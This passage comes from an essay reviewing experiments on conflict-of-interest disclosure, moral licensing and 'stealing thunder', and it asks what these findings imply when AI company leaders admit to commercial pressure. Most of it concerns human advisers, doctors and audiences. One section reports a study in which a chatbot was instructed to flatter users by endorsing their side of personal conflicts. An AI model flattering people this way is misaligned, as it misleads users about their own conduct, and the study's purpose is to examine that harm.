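In the first experiment, advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. Each of 97 advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and was told that 409 were filled. Each advisee saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for guessing within 10 of the right number. The adviser earned $5 if the advisee's guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. The average advice was 28.86 dots above the right number without disclosure and 91.52 above it with disclosure. A third of the advisers without disclosure, and two thirds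 with it, knowingly gave a figure so high that an advisee who followed it would lose the reward.

In the next experiment, 101 new advisers chose between earning $5 if the advisee's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. When the advisee would not learn about this choice, 63% took the conflicted $10 deal. When advisers knew beforehand that the advisee would learn about it, only 33% took that deal, and the average bias fell from 62.12 dots to 7.85. Advisers who turned the deal down earned $1.79 on average, against $3.33 for those who accepted it, and 74% of those who turned it down gave an ethical reason.

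The last experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 23% when they could choose whether to disclose and 16% when they had to. The gap between voluntary and mandatory disclosure was too small to be statistically reliable.

| Experiment and rule | Advisers who accepted the conflict | Average bias among those who accepted | Average bias among all advisers |
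|---|---|---|---|
| No option to refuse, no disclosure | All had it | 28.86 | 28.86 |
| No option to refuse, disclosure | All had it | 91.52 | 91.52 |
| Pittsburgh residents, no disclosure | 63% | 98.61 | 62.12 |
| Pittsburgh residents, mandatory disclosure | 33% | 52.41 | 7.85 |
| Alumni, no disclosure | 39% | 143.66 | 56.68 |
| Alumni, voluntary disclosure | 23% | 136.15 | 31.87 |
| Alumni, mandatory disclosure | 16% | 145.79 | 22.94 |

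Among the alumni, those who accepted the conflict inflated their advice by roughly 140 dots under every rule, so disclosure improved the average almost entirely by leading more people to turn the conflict down.

It didn't make them worse, either. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel freer to behave badly when they can say they were honest about a conflict they couldn't avoid than when they chose the conflict. This is plausible but not well established. Only 17 people in one experiment and 14 in the other accepted a conflict under mandatory disclosure, and people who accept a conflict knowing it will be disclosed may be different sorts of people from those who accept one in secret.

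The advisers most like an AI executive who makes an admission are those who accepted a conflict of interest and then chose to disclose it. Among the alumni, 20 advisers accepted the conflict when disclosure was voluntary, and 11 of them disclosed it. Most of the 11 gave ethical reasons, such as the advisee's right to know. The group's advice was still 117.82 dots too high on average, compared with 158.56 for the nine who didn't disclose. Eleven people are too few to settle much, but they show that someone can disclose a conflict for ethical reasons and still give very misleading advice.

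The experiment's design also strengthened the effect of voluntary disclosure. If an adviser declined to disclose, the researchers told the advisee. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict disclosed that they had, which made anyone who stayed silent look suspicious. Few people would notice if an AI company failed to mention a conflict, so voluntary disclosure by labs would probably deter less than it did in the experiment.

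### Norms, penalties and reputation

Some experiments have found that disclosure improves advice even when advisers can't refuse the conflict. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds people of the norms of their role. Research participants who played financial advisers, a role they associated with self-interest, tended to give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. Participants who played medical advisers tended to give less biased advice, as did real professionals in both fields, who are often trained to put clients first.

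AI companies have no equally settled norm. An engineer at a frontier lab might see the job as protecting the public or as shipping a product before a rival does. If Sah is right, the wording of an admission could affect how staff behave, though none of these experiments tested this. Saying "every lab faces this pressure" might remind staff that giving in is normal, while stating what the lab owes the public might discourage them from giving in.

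Penalties have also made a difference. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, paired 101 advisers with 101 investors. Each investor predicted a hidden number and could either bet on being right or keep the money. The adviser knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so honest advice was the midpoint, 38. But if the investor bet, the adviser's bonus grew with the investor's prediction. In some sessions the investor could also give up 10 points to have a bad adviser fined 25.

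| | No fines possible | Fines possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict hidden | 20 | 20 |
| Conflict disclosed | 15 | 10 |

The numbers show how far the average adviser strayed from 38. Disclosure alone produced no reliable change, so it did not backfire. Church and Kuang think this was because investors could refuse to bet. When advisers' conflicts were public and fines were impossible, 22% of investors did refuse, which cost their advisers the whole bonus. Fines alone had no effect, presumably because investors who didn't know about the conflict had no reason to suspect anyone. Only disclosure and fines together clearly reduced the bias.

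The threat of a fine curbed exaggeration even though investors seldom imposed one. An adviser who pushed the investor's prediction up by 20 gained 8 points. Only 15% of investors who were told of a conflict chose to impose the fine, so the expected penalty was less than 4 points. An adviser who knew this and cared only about points would have kept exaggerating, but the advisers could not know how rarely investors would impose the fine. A regulator with real powers might similarly influence labs more than its record of fines would suggest, at least until the labs learned how often it used those powers.

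The results on reputation are more mixed. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisees received feedback and advisers could build a reputation over several rounds. Disclosure also helped clients in Burdea and Kopányi-Peuker's *Disclosure of conflict of interest in long-run relationships*, a conference paper on repeated advice. Biased advisers exaggerated less, and clients discounted their advice more.

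But Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found the reverse. Their 72 participants played many rounds in which clients rated advisers from one to five stars and used the ratings to choose between them. Each adviser estimated the value of two jars of coins, earning 75 cents for each client who chose that adviser and 50 cents more if the client then took jar A. Without disclosure, advisers did not favour jar A. With disclosure, they valued a jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients did not give them lower ratings for it. Deck and Tracy conclude that concern for reputation can keep advisers honest until disclosure makes them feel that dishonesty is permitted. The effect was small, and only marginally significant in some analyses. They also note that advisers had little incentive to cheat, because most of their income came from being chosen.

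Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, explain the disagreement by arguing that the favourable experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisers a very narrow range for the true value, and when many suggested figures outside it, feedback exposed them as liars. In Church and Kuang's experiment, as Church and Kuang themselves pointed out, an adviser whose figure was too far out was always fined if the investor asked for it. Cain and Banker also say that in some of Sah's designs the medical advisers knew the option they were recommending was worse, while the financial advisers could plausibly claim to believe in theirs. When Sah removed this difference, the results showed only that medical norms reduce deliberate lying.

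In medicine, by contrast, most bias is unintentional. A doctor who takes consulting fees from a drug company may sincerely think its drug is the best. Disclosure in these laboratory games is like being told that your doctor lies to you, whereas a real patient is told only that the doctor might be biased.

Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection makes sense of the pattern. Intention can't be the whole explanation, because Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots, and disclosure still made their advice worse when they couldn't refuse the conflict. But their advisees had no way to catch them. Deck and Tracy used jars of coins so that advisers could always claim an honest mistake. Disclosure backfired in both experiments. It did better when the other side could discover bad advice and act on it.

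The situation at AI companies is currently closer to the coin-jar experiment. Outsiders don't know how long a lab ought to test a model, so they can't easily tell whether its decision is reasonable or just convenient for the lab. Even auditors with access to internal records would find many of these decisions arguable.

### How well moral licensing has held up

The evidence for the general theory of moral licensing is weaker than the evidence from the experiments on advisers. In the classic demonstration, from 2001, Monin and Miller found that people who had picked a Black applicant for one job were afterwards more likely to recommend a White applicant for another. Researchers have since reported similar effects in charitable giving, green shopping, cheating and many other areas.

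Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, checked this literature by rerunning 22 randomly selected studies online. Moore, who co-authored the coin-jar experiment, was on the team. They set their methods in advance and aimed for two and a half times the original number of participants. They excluded one study because its materials had changed in meaning over the years, and counted 25 findings in the rest.

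| Result | Original studies | Repeated studies |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing (good behaviour, then worse) | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency (good behaviour, then better) | 4% | 20% |
| No clear effect | 24% | 72% |

Consistency, the opposite of licensing, was more common. Only two of the 25 findings (8%) showed licensing, and one of those was only marginally significant. In the clearer one, which has some relevance to companies with a mission, people who earned money through an online platform with a social purpose reported less of their income for tax.

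Other checks also raise doubts. FORRT's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a failure to reproduce another well-known study in three attempts, the last with 940 people. *Licensing via Credentials*, a registered replication of Monin and Miller's work, discusses how unpublished failures have distorted the literature. Earlier meta-analyses put the effect between 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations, which is small to medium. Correcting for missing negative results gives 0.18 by one method and −0.05, effectively zero, by another.

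The newest meta-analysis suggests that licensing depends on whether other people are watching. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants in total. When other people could see what participants did, the effect was 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.51 after correction for publication bias. When nobody could see, the corrected effect was −0.01. In the paper's statistical model, the data from the observed experiments supported an effect by a factor of about nine, and the data from the unobserved experiments supported no effect by about the same factor.

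Rotella and colleagues therefore think that people are managing their reputations. Somebody who has just looked generous in front of others can be slightly less generous and still look good. This could also explain why Donnelly's online studies found so little. But the reputation explanation relies on a comparison between different experiments, and those with an audience may also differ from the others in other ways.

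A chief executive who makes an admission has an audience, but most of the decisions that matter afterwards, such as whether to drop a test, are made in private, and it's not clear which of Rotella's two groups they resemble. Donnelly and colleagues also list a finding that good deeds requiring no sacrifice tend to license later bad behavior, while those that require one encourage consistency. On that view, a speech that takes no sacrifice would be riskier than a promise that does. They list the finding among several proposed conditions that researchers don't yet understand well, so it is at most a hint.

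None of this overturns the results of the coin-jar and house experiments. The studies that Donnelly's team repeated asked people to do something like recall a good deed or choose a green product, and then measured some other behaviour. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict has a much more direct excuse, because the listener was warned about that specific advice. So there is decent evidence that people mislead others more after warning them, but much weaker evidence that candour earns a company moral credit it can later use to excuse other bad behaviour.

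### Doctors and drug-company payments

Doctors can refuse money from drug companies, so Sah and Loewenstein's laboratory results suggest that public disclosure should lead some of them to turn it down. Sah and Loewenstein point to the District of Columbia, which required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs. Spending there, including gifts to doctors, drifted downwards between 2007 and 2010. The two researchers acknowledge that it isn't clear whether the doctors or the companies pulled back, and a downward trend in one place might also have other causes.

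Deck and Tracy summarise several studies of American disclosure laws. In one, Guo and Sriram found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The fall in both suggests that doctors became more cautious about prescribing these drugs at all, which might be good or bad for patients. If drug companies' payments to doctors had only been steering patients towards expensive brands, one would expect generic prescriptions to rise when publicity weakened that influence.

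Disclosure had a less encouraging effect on the payments themselves. Guo and colleagues reported that average payments to prescribers hardly changed after the federal disclosure law, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. Chen and colleagues compared states and found that where the law required public posting, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more.

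This is a problem for Sah and Loewenstein's attractive idea that disclosure is self-calibrating. They argued that the more tempting a gift is, the more embarrassing it is to disclose, so publicity should discourage both free pens and paid holidays. In these studies, disclosure seems to have discouraged only the smaller gifts. Doctors with little to gain dropped out, while those with a lot to gain carried on, possibly because patients seldom looked at the disclosures. An AI company might likewise give up some minor arrangement that looks bad in public and keep the investment deal that determines its release schedule.

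### Whether AI companies could avoid their conflicts

AI leaders tend to describe their incentives as imposed from outside, as Hassabis did when he spoke of a prisoners' dilemma. If they are right, the labs are in the same position as the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's research who couldn't refuse a conflict of interest and behaved worse after disclosing it.

They are partly right, because no single lab can stop its rivals from releasing models early. But the founders chose to enter this competition, and a company can leave it or slow down if it accepts the consequences. Cain opens his dissertation with the journalist James Surowiecki's 2002 remark about Wall Street that most conflicts bankers called unavoidable "only seem so, because avoiding them makes it harder to get rich". The same applies to a lab whose conflict is unavoidable only if it must stay at the frontier. Staying is a choice,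 though there may be good reasons for it, such as keeping worse actors from taking the lead.

The broad pressure of the race also includes many smaller conflicts of interest that one company could refuse. Anthropic, for example, chose to keep paying for its classifiers. A lab can decide whether the person who approves a release earns a bonus for releasing on time, whether the team that tests a model reports to the team that sells it, and whether outside testers depend on the lab's goodwill for their next contract. American regulators faced a similar problem when accounting firms sold consulting to the companies they audited. They made the firms disclose their fees, but, as Loewenstein and colleagues note, regulation also led to the separation of auditing from consulting, which removed the conflict.

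Disclosure has the best chance of improving conduct where a lab can still refuse the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's study, advisers knew before they chose a deal that the advisee would hear about it. Anthropic had already taken its investors' money when Olah spoke at the Vatican, so his speech couldn't deter that decision. A standing duty to publish specific conflicts could influence the next decision. If a lab knew it would have to report every test it shortened for commercial reasons, some managers would presumably keep the full test, while others would look for a way around the rule. Cain warns that people will go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure, so a lab might plan a shorter test from the start.

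Talk of an inescapable race may also do harm itself. If licensing depends on being able to say "I was honest about something I couldn't help", leaders who persuade themselves that they have no choice may use that excuse even when they could choose otherwise. This goes beyond Sah and Loewenstein's evidence, because they varied whether advisers had a choice, not whether advisers believed they had one. Still, whenever a lab's leaders blame the race, outsiders have reason to ask which specific pressures the lab could resist and what it would lose by resisting them.

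Cain and Banker's most practical worry, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that a profession that relies on disclosure may stop trying to get rid of its conflicts of interest. An AI company could do the same if it treated admitting its bad incentives as enough.

### From an adviser to a company

Applying these findings to a company requires several further assumptions. In the experiments, the same person disclosed the conflict and gave the biased advice. Olah gave the speech, but other people at Anthropic make many of the decisions that commercial pressure affects, and it isn't obvious that his candour would make them less scrupulous. *Licensing via Credentials* mentions evidence that people can feel licensed by the good behaviour of others in their group, but given how licensing effects have held up in general, that is weak support for predictions about a company.

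Advisers might well behave worse when they act as a group. Cain reviews research in which groups cooperated less with each other than individuals did and made stingier offers in bargaining games. He infers that advisers who see themselves as a team, separate from the uninformed public, may give more self-interested advice, though he grants that the evidence is open to dispute. But companies have lawyers, safety staff and employees who may object, unlike the anonymous advisers in the laboratory.

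Timing and content differ too. In the house-price experiment, the adviser's disclosure appeared directly beneath the advice and was about that advice. A general speech in May is not tied to a release decision in October in that way. A lab that published a safety report with a new model, and said in the report that competition had shortened the testing, would be much closer to the experiment. Readers should watch for strategic exaggeration in the rest of such a report.

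Participants in the laboratory had only a few dollars at stake and were strangers who would never hear of each other again. An AI company's concern for its long-term reputation could restrain it, but it may also have billions of dollars at stake in a launch. Deck and Tracy could not say whether reputation would still keep advisers honest if the temptations were much larger. Their advisers also earned most of their pay by being trusted, whereas an AI company whose customers care mainly about price and performance would have less to lose from being distrusted.

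The experimenters also knew the right answer, so they could calculate that an adviser's estimate was 91.52 dots too high for a grid with 409 filled dots. There is no equivalent figure for the weeks of testing a new model needs, or for the share of computing power an AI lab ought to spend on safety. We therefore can't use the size of the experimental effect to estimate how much an admission might change a lab's behaviour. Measuring that would require records of individual decisions from before and after the admission, preferably alongside those of a similar lab that had made no admission, and the labs themselves hold most of those records.

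## How disclosure changes the audience's trust and choices

An adviser who exaggerates after disclosing a conflict does no harm if the listener discounts the advice by the same amount. The estimators in the coin-jar experiment didn't discount the advice enough, and they earned less than those who weren't told of a conflict. An AI leader's admission likewise helps outsiders only if they respond to it sensibly.

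### Four possible responses

Some listeners ignore a disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of patients worried little or not at all about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. This is probably in part because people don't know what to do with the information. A patient who learns that a doctor takes consulting fees still doesn't know how much more often the doctor prescribes that company's drug.

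Others discount the advice, but not enough. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from the number they have just heard and adjust too little, even when they know it may be biased.

Discounting by about the right amount is harder because it requires a decent estimate of the bias. The fourth response is to trust the adviser more. A listener may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or reason that a company wouldn't pay a consultant who knew nothing.

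After Olah's address, even a careful listener would struggle to judge how much to discount for the incentives, because Olah did not indicate how strongly they affect a lab's decisions.

### Distrusting advice and following it anyway

People can also distrust advice and still follow it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this in the six dice experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*. For the first, they recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who would roll one of two dice for a prize. Die A's prizes included a $20 Amazon voucher, while none of die B's was worth more than about $5. In a pre-test, 98% of people preferred die A.

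Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. Half of these advisers had to copy out a statement that ended "it is in my interest that you choose die B". The chooser read the full list of prizes and the adviser's recommendation, then chose a die while the adviser watched.

When advisers recommended the worse die, 81% of choosers took it if the adviser had disclosed the conflict of interest, compared with 52% (53% in the fuller write-up) if the adviser had not. Yet disclosure lowered trust from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. Choosers also liked their adviser slightly less and were less pleased with their choice. The researchers call this combination the *burden of disclosure*.

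| Choosers who followed bad advice | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes (top prize $50) | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser knew about a prize the chooser couldn't see | 64% | 87% |
| Choice made after the adviser had left | 15% | 59% |
| Choice made in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| The same choosers, after a chance to change their minds | 28% | 50% |

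When prizes were larger, fewer people chose the worse die if the adviser's conflict of interest was hidden, but not if the adviser disclosed it. Even the larger prizes were trivial compared with the stakes of a medical or political decision, and most rows compare only about 50 or 60 pairs of people.

Loewenstein and colleagues propose two causes, the *panhandler effect* and *insinuation anxiety*. In the panhandler effect, an adviser who says "I gain if you choose B" may mean it as a warning, but the chooser hears a request for a favour. Many people give money to a beggar who asks them directly, though they would have crossed the street to avoid being asked. Insinuation anxiety is the fear that turning down the advice will look like an accusation. A patient who declines to join a drug trial may seem cautious, but if the doctor has just disclosed a fee for referring patients, refusing suggests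 that the patient thinks the fee has corrupted the doctor.

The dice experiments mostly concern the panhandler effect. Choosers who heard a disclosure felt more pressure to help the adviser, and this pressure statistically accounted for much of the rise in compliance. The evidence on insinuation anxiety comes from a role-play in which people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor disclosed a financial interest, they trusted him less but said they would find it harder to refuse the treatment, for fear of implying that he was corrupt.

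Sah and colleagues doubt that choosers picked the worse die, B, just to be kind, although it gave both people a prize. Choosers were less willing to help when they learned of the adviser's interest from somebody else, even though the adviser stood to gain just as much. But 59% of choosers still picked die B after the adviser had left, so some may have wanted the adviser to get something.

### Ways to relieve the pressure

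In one experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 52% did when a note from the researchers disclosed it. A follow-up experiment also varied whether the adviser knew about the note. Compliance was 92% when the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, 72% when the note did so and the adviser knew, and 47% when the adviser didn't know. Trust was about equally low in all of these groups. Sah and colleagues conclude that the information reduces trust, while the pressure to comply comes largely from each person knowing that the other knows about the conflict.

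Giving choosers time to reconsider also helped. When they chose in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, 88% took the worse die. That fell to 50% when they could change their minds after the adviser left. None of the choosers who had heard no disclosure switched. Letting people choose in private from the start also lowered compliance with the advice, but disclosure still raised it from 15% to 59%.

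A second adviser without a conflict seems an obvious remedy, and Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in their 2011 research. People who heard only a conflicted adviser took the advice more or less at face value, with or without a disclosure. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an unconflicted adviser. But according to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only under four conditions:

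- The unbiased adviser's lack of a conflict was disclosed.
- The biased adviser's conflict was disclosed.
- The conflicted advice was clearly biased.
- Both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

Debates about AI rarely meet all four conditions. Many independent experts have worked for a lab, hold shares in one or receive grants from one, and some critics have commercial interests too. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because a lab's proposal for light regulation can be both reasonable and convenient for the lab. The last is easier, because a committee can hear a chief executive and an independent expert in the same session.

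### Readers who discount heavily

People who read about a conflict of interest seem to react quite differently. For *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each respondent read nine short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of an author's possible conflict of interest and said how it changed their trust.

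On average, a conflict of interest cut trust in economics findings by 28%. Trust fell by 34% among the public and 25% among top economists.

Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict. This figure is higher because readers already expect some papers to be conflicted, so they have partly marked down every paper before they see a disclosure. A simplified calculation shows how the two numbers fit together. Suppose a clean paper is worth 1 and a conflicted one 0.61, and that readers expect 39% of papers to be conflicted, which is the share the researchers found in the *American Economic Review*. Before any disclosure, a paper is worth:

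0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.61 ≈ 0.85

When readers learn that a source has a conflict of interest, its value drops from 0.85 to 0.61, or 28%. The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If people already assume commercial pressure affects every lab, an admission will lower their trust only a little, but this small drop doesn't mean they think the pressure is harmless.

A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced trust by 37%, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by only 44%. Control over information mattered more than the size of the payment. When a company supplied private data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but when it waived that right, trust rose by 12%. This suggests that people would care whether outside researchers who test an AI model need the lab's permission to publish.

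The percentages are approximate because respondents chose from phrases, which the researchers turned into numbers, counting "somewhat" as a 20% change and "seriously" as 50%. The researchers believe these choices make their estimates conservative. The survey also told people that it was about conflicts of interest and asked them directly how each one affected their trust, so nobody could overlook the disclosure.

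The readers in this survey also faced none of the dice choosers' social pressures. They were alone, the author would never learn their answer, and no one would lose a prize if they doubted the author. They only had to state an opinion, and the dice choosers' stated trust fell too, so the two results are compatible. The survey measured opinions of a conflicted source, and the dice experiments show that people may not act on those opinions when the source is watching.

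In the survey, when a paper on financial trading was by someone who had received a $1 million consulting fee, trust fell by 36% among economists who study competition between firms, but by only 15% among financial economists. The competition specialists were more forgiving than the financial economists when an expert witness wrote a paper about supermarket mergers. Barrios and colleagues suspect that researchers admit bias in others more readily than in close colleagues. AI researchers who advise governments may be similarly forgiving of friends at the labs.

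### Whether candour earns credit

Olah chose to speak about Anthropic's incentives, while American securities law required the company to describe its risks to investors. An experiment in *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli, 2015) suggests that audiences care whether a disclosure is voluntary or required. Participants read an email in which an insurance agent recommended one of two identical car policies, supposedly for its better customer service. Some versions disclosed that the agent earned a higher commission on that policy, and some of these added that the law required the disclosure.

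People discounted the agent's recommendation when they learned of the commission. They discounted it further, and trusted the agent less, when they read that the law required the disclosure. Without that notice, some readers apparently gave the agent credit for being honest. This suggests that a company earns more goodwill by volunteering a conflict of interest than by reporting the same conflict under a rule.

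Sah and Feiler, in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, found no such credit for volunteering a conflict. In one of their experiments, advisers introduced the disclosure with "I would like you to know", and 50% of clients then wanted a different adviser, compared with 27% of clients who heard no disclosure. When the researchers compared voluntary and compulsory wording, trust fell by similar amounts. So it's unclear whether volunteering a conflict softens the loss of trust. Both teams found that people were more sceptical after a disclosure, even a voluntary one, than after no disclosure.

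In Sah and Feiler's voluntary-disclosure experiment, the adviser recommended the better of two lotteries, and clients could check this because they saw all the prizes. Clients still trusted the adviser less after a disclosure, which Sah and Feiler call the *disclosure penalty*. They think people blame the conflict of interest on the adviser's character without considering outside causes. In another experiment, clients with full information were more likely to reject the better lottery after a disclosure (13%) than without one (4%). Disclosure can therefore make people too sceptical as well as too trusting.

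Two things offset the loss of trust from disclosure. When advisers recommended the better lottery even though they would have earned a bonus for recommending the worse one, disclosing the bonus did not reduce trust, apparently because it also showed that they had given up the money. And when clients learned both about the bonus and that the researchers had imposed it without giving the adviser a say, they rated the adviser as more trustworthy than when they heard nothing about a bonus.

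AI leaders have blamed outside causes for their bad incentives. Hassabis cited a prisoners' dilemma, and Olah cited pressures on every lab. Olah's request for harsh critics also sounds like advice against his own interest. If audiences respond as the clients in Sah and Feiler's experiment did, such admissions could leave a company more trusted than silence would. But in the experiment, the explanation was true and the adviser's sacrifice was real. AI founders chose to enter the race, and inviting criticism requires little of a company until it has to act on some of it. Sah and Feiler also tested the outside-cause explanation only with advisers who recommended against their own interest, so it might not help an executive who recommends something that benefits the company.

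Disclosure can also raise trust when people give it little thought. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports one field study and five experiments on sponsored blog posts. Readers who saw a short, clear disclosure trusted the blogger more and thought better of the recommendation and the sponsor. They seem to have taken the sponsorship as evidence that the blogger was an expert. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

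These readers had many other things to look at, unlike the dice choosers. Most people come across an AI executive's admission in similar conditions, as a line or two in a news story, and may mainly remember that an important person spoke frankly at the Vatican.

### Patients and investors

Field studies test disclosure on people with more at stake. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 1,903 patients at a large American hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients' reminder letters disclosed this, with or without an explanation of the risks and benefits.

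In a survey after the appointments, patients who had received a disclosure letter knew more about their doctor's financial ties than other patients did. But they trusted the doctor and the hospital just as much, and were no more likely to cancel or miss the appointment. The letters met most of the conditions that had helped in the dice experiments, since the doctor didn't deliver the news and patients could think about it at home. Removing the social pressure to comply evidently doesn't make people discount advice. Patients who need treatment may prefer not to doubt their doctor, and changing doctors takes effort.

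Publicity about a whole profession may affect trust differently from an individual's own disclosure. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* analysed repeated surveys of 1,388 American adults before and after the government began publishing companies' payments to doctors. Publication was associated with lower trust in the medical profession and in people's own doctors, whether or not they knew their doctor had taken money. A review of patients' views, *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, cites studies in which patients' trust in doctors who disclosed their own ties stayed the same or rose.

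If that pattern holds for AI, a lab that admits its own conflicts might keep its customers' trust, while a statement about "every frontier AI lab" would lower trust in the industry, including any company that has resisted the pressure. But the decline in the survey analysis could have other causes, and AI users don't have the personal relationship with a lab that patients have with a doctor.

Investors can ignore a stock analyst much more easily than patients can change doctors, but many don't seem to discount the advice either. Taha and Petrocelli point to substantial evidence that analysts are too optimistic about companies whose investment banking business their employers want. Sah and Feiler cite Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2007 study of small investors as evidence that many people take conflicted advice at face value because they don't know about the conflict or aren't thinking about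 it.

### Trust in AI companies

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond when an AI company admits that its own incentives are bad. The closest evidence concerns warnings about AI products. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

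The warning slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. As in the dice experiments, trust fell but people's choices didn't improve. The cause must be partly different, since the chatbot earned nothing from users' decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works through feelings, such as feeling understood, which the warning didn't change, and that people think such warnings apply to others.

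Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and people had become less likely to trust businesses to use it responsibly. In the same research, published as Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), 79% of adults under 30 lacked that trust. AI leaders' admissions clearly didn't prevent this decline, but we can't tell from these surveys whether they slowed it or contributed to it.

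Professional communicators, like commentators on AI, disagree about the AI leaders' motives. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling described the leaders' warnings as part fundraising and "probably a little part ego", while Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives see the warnings as genuine concern. Listeners could likewise see an admission about incentives as self-interested or sincere.

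People say that actions requiring sacrifice would impress them more. In an August survey by Just Capital (2026), 55% of Americans said that a pause in AI development would increase their trust in AI models. Sah and Feiler's advisers similarly earned trust by recommending something against their own interest, though people may be wrong about what would increase their trust.

### Legislators, journalists and the public

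Legislators who question an AI executive are the audience most like the people who chose dice. They meet the executive in person, and both sides know what the company wants. The company may also be a large employer or donor, which gives the legislator more reason to avoid offence than a stranger choosing a die had. After an executive has admitted to commercial pressure, rejecting the company's preferred bill could feel like an accusation of bad faith. But Olah asked people to say hard things, which might make rejecting it easier, and experienced politicians are used to refusing lobbyists.

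The remedies from the dice experiments would be easy to try. Committee staff could describe the company's financial interests before the hearing, so that members don't depend on the executive for the information. Members could also wait a few weeks before deciding. A secret vote is less suitable, because it would also prevent citizens from holding the legislators to account.

Journalists usually write after the executive has gone, which makes them more like the survey respondents. Barrios and colleagues tried to include business journalists in their survey, but received only 184 responses and left them out, so there is little direct evidence about journalists. A reporter who relies on a lab for interviews and early access to models has a relationship to protect, and may feel some of the pressure that an adviser's presence creates. News organisations could tell readers about such arrangements,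 especially if a company can review an article before publication. The survey suggests readers would care about this a great deal.

People rarely have to decide anything when they hear a public admission, so the burden of disclosure matters less for them. They are more like the blog readers, who gave a disclosure little thought and became more trusting, or the patients, who understood it and carried on as before. Reporters could encourage them to think harder by connecting the admission to a particular choice. For example, a reporter writing about Amodei's classifiers could explain how much money a company would save by switching them off, and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

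## Admitting a fault before critics raise it

An AI leader who admits to commercial pressure before a reporter or legislator asks about it can benefit in two ways. The first is *pre-emptive self-disclosure*, which researchers call "stealing thunder". Revealing damaging information about oneself before someone else does can make the speaker more credible and the information seem less serious. The second is *inoculation*, which means exposing people to a weakened form of a criticism so that they resist the full version later.

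Stealing thunder is easy to confuse with inoculation because both begin with a speaker bringing up an awkward point. The difference is whether the speaker then concedes the point, as in stealing thunder, or argues against it. *Countering accusations with inoculation* (Einwiller and Johar, 2013) recommends self-disclosure to companies when an accusation is true and inoculation when it is false.

### Getting the bad news out first

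*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two classic mock-trial experiments. In the first, 257 college students received one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out damaging evidence about the defendant, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor repeated it. In the second experiment, another 148 students received a negligence case in which either the opposing lawyer or the plaintiff's main witness revealed damaging evidence about that witness. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less harm when the side it hurt mentioned it first. Further analysis suggested that the verdicts changed because that side seemed more credible.

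Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that when a lawyer revealed damaging evidence before the opposing lawyer did, mock jurors reinterpreted it as less damaging, even if the lawyer hadn't played it down. The tactic worked whether or not the opposing lawyer mentioned the evidence again.

These results support the hypothesis that admissions weaken accountability. Juries have real power, and these mock jurors judged the same fact more leniently because of who told them first. Companies seem to benefit too. Einwiller and Johar cite research by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), among others, in which people found companies more credible and the crisis less severe when the companies announced their own failures.

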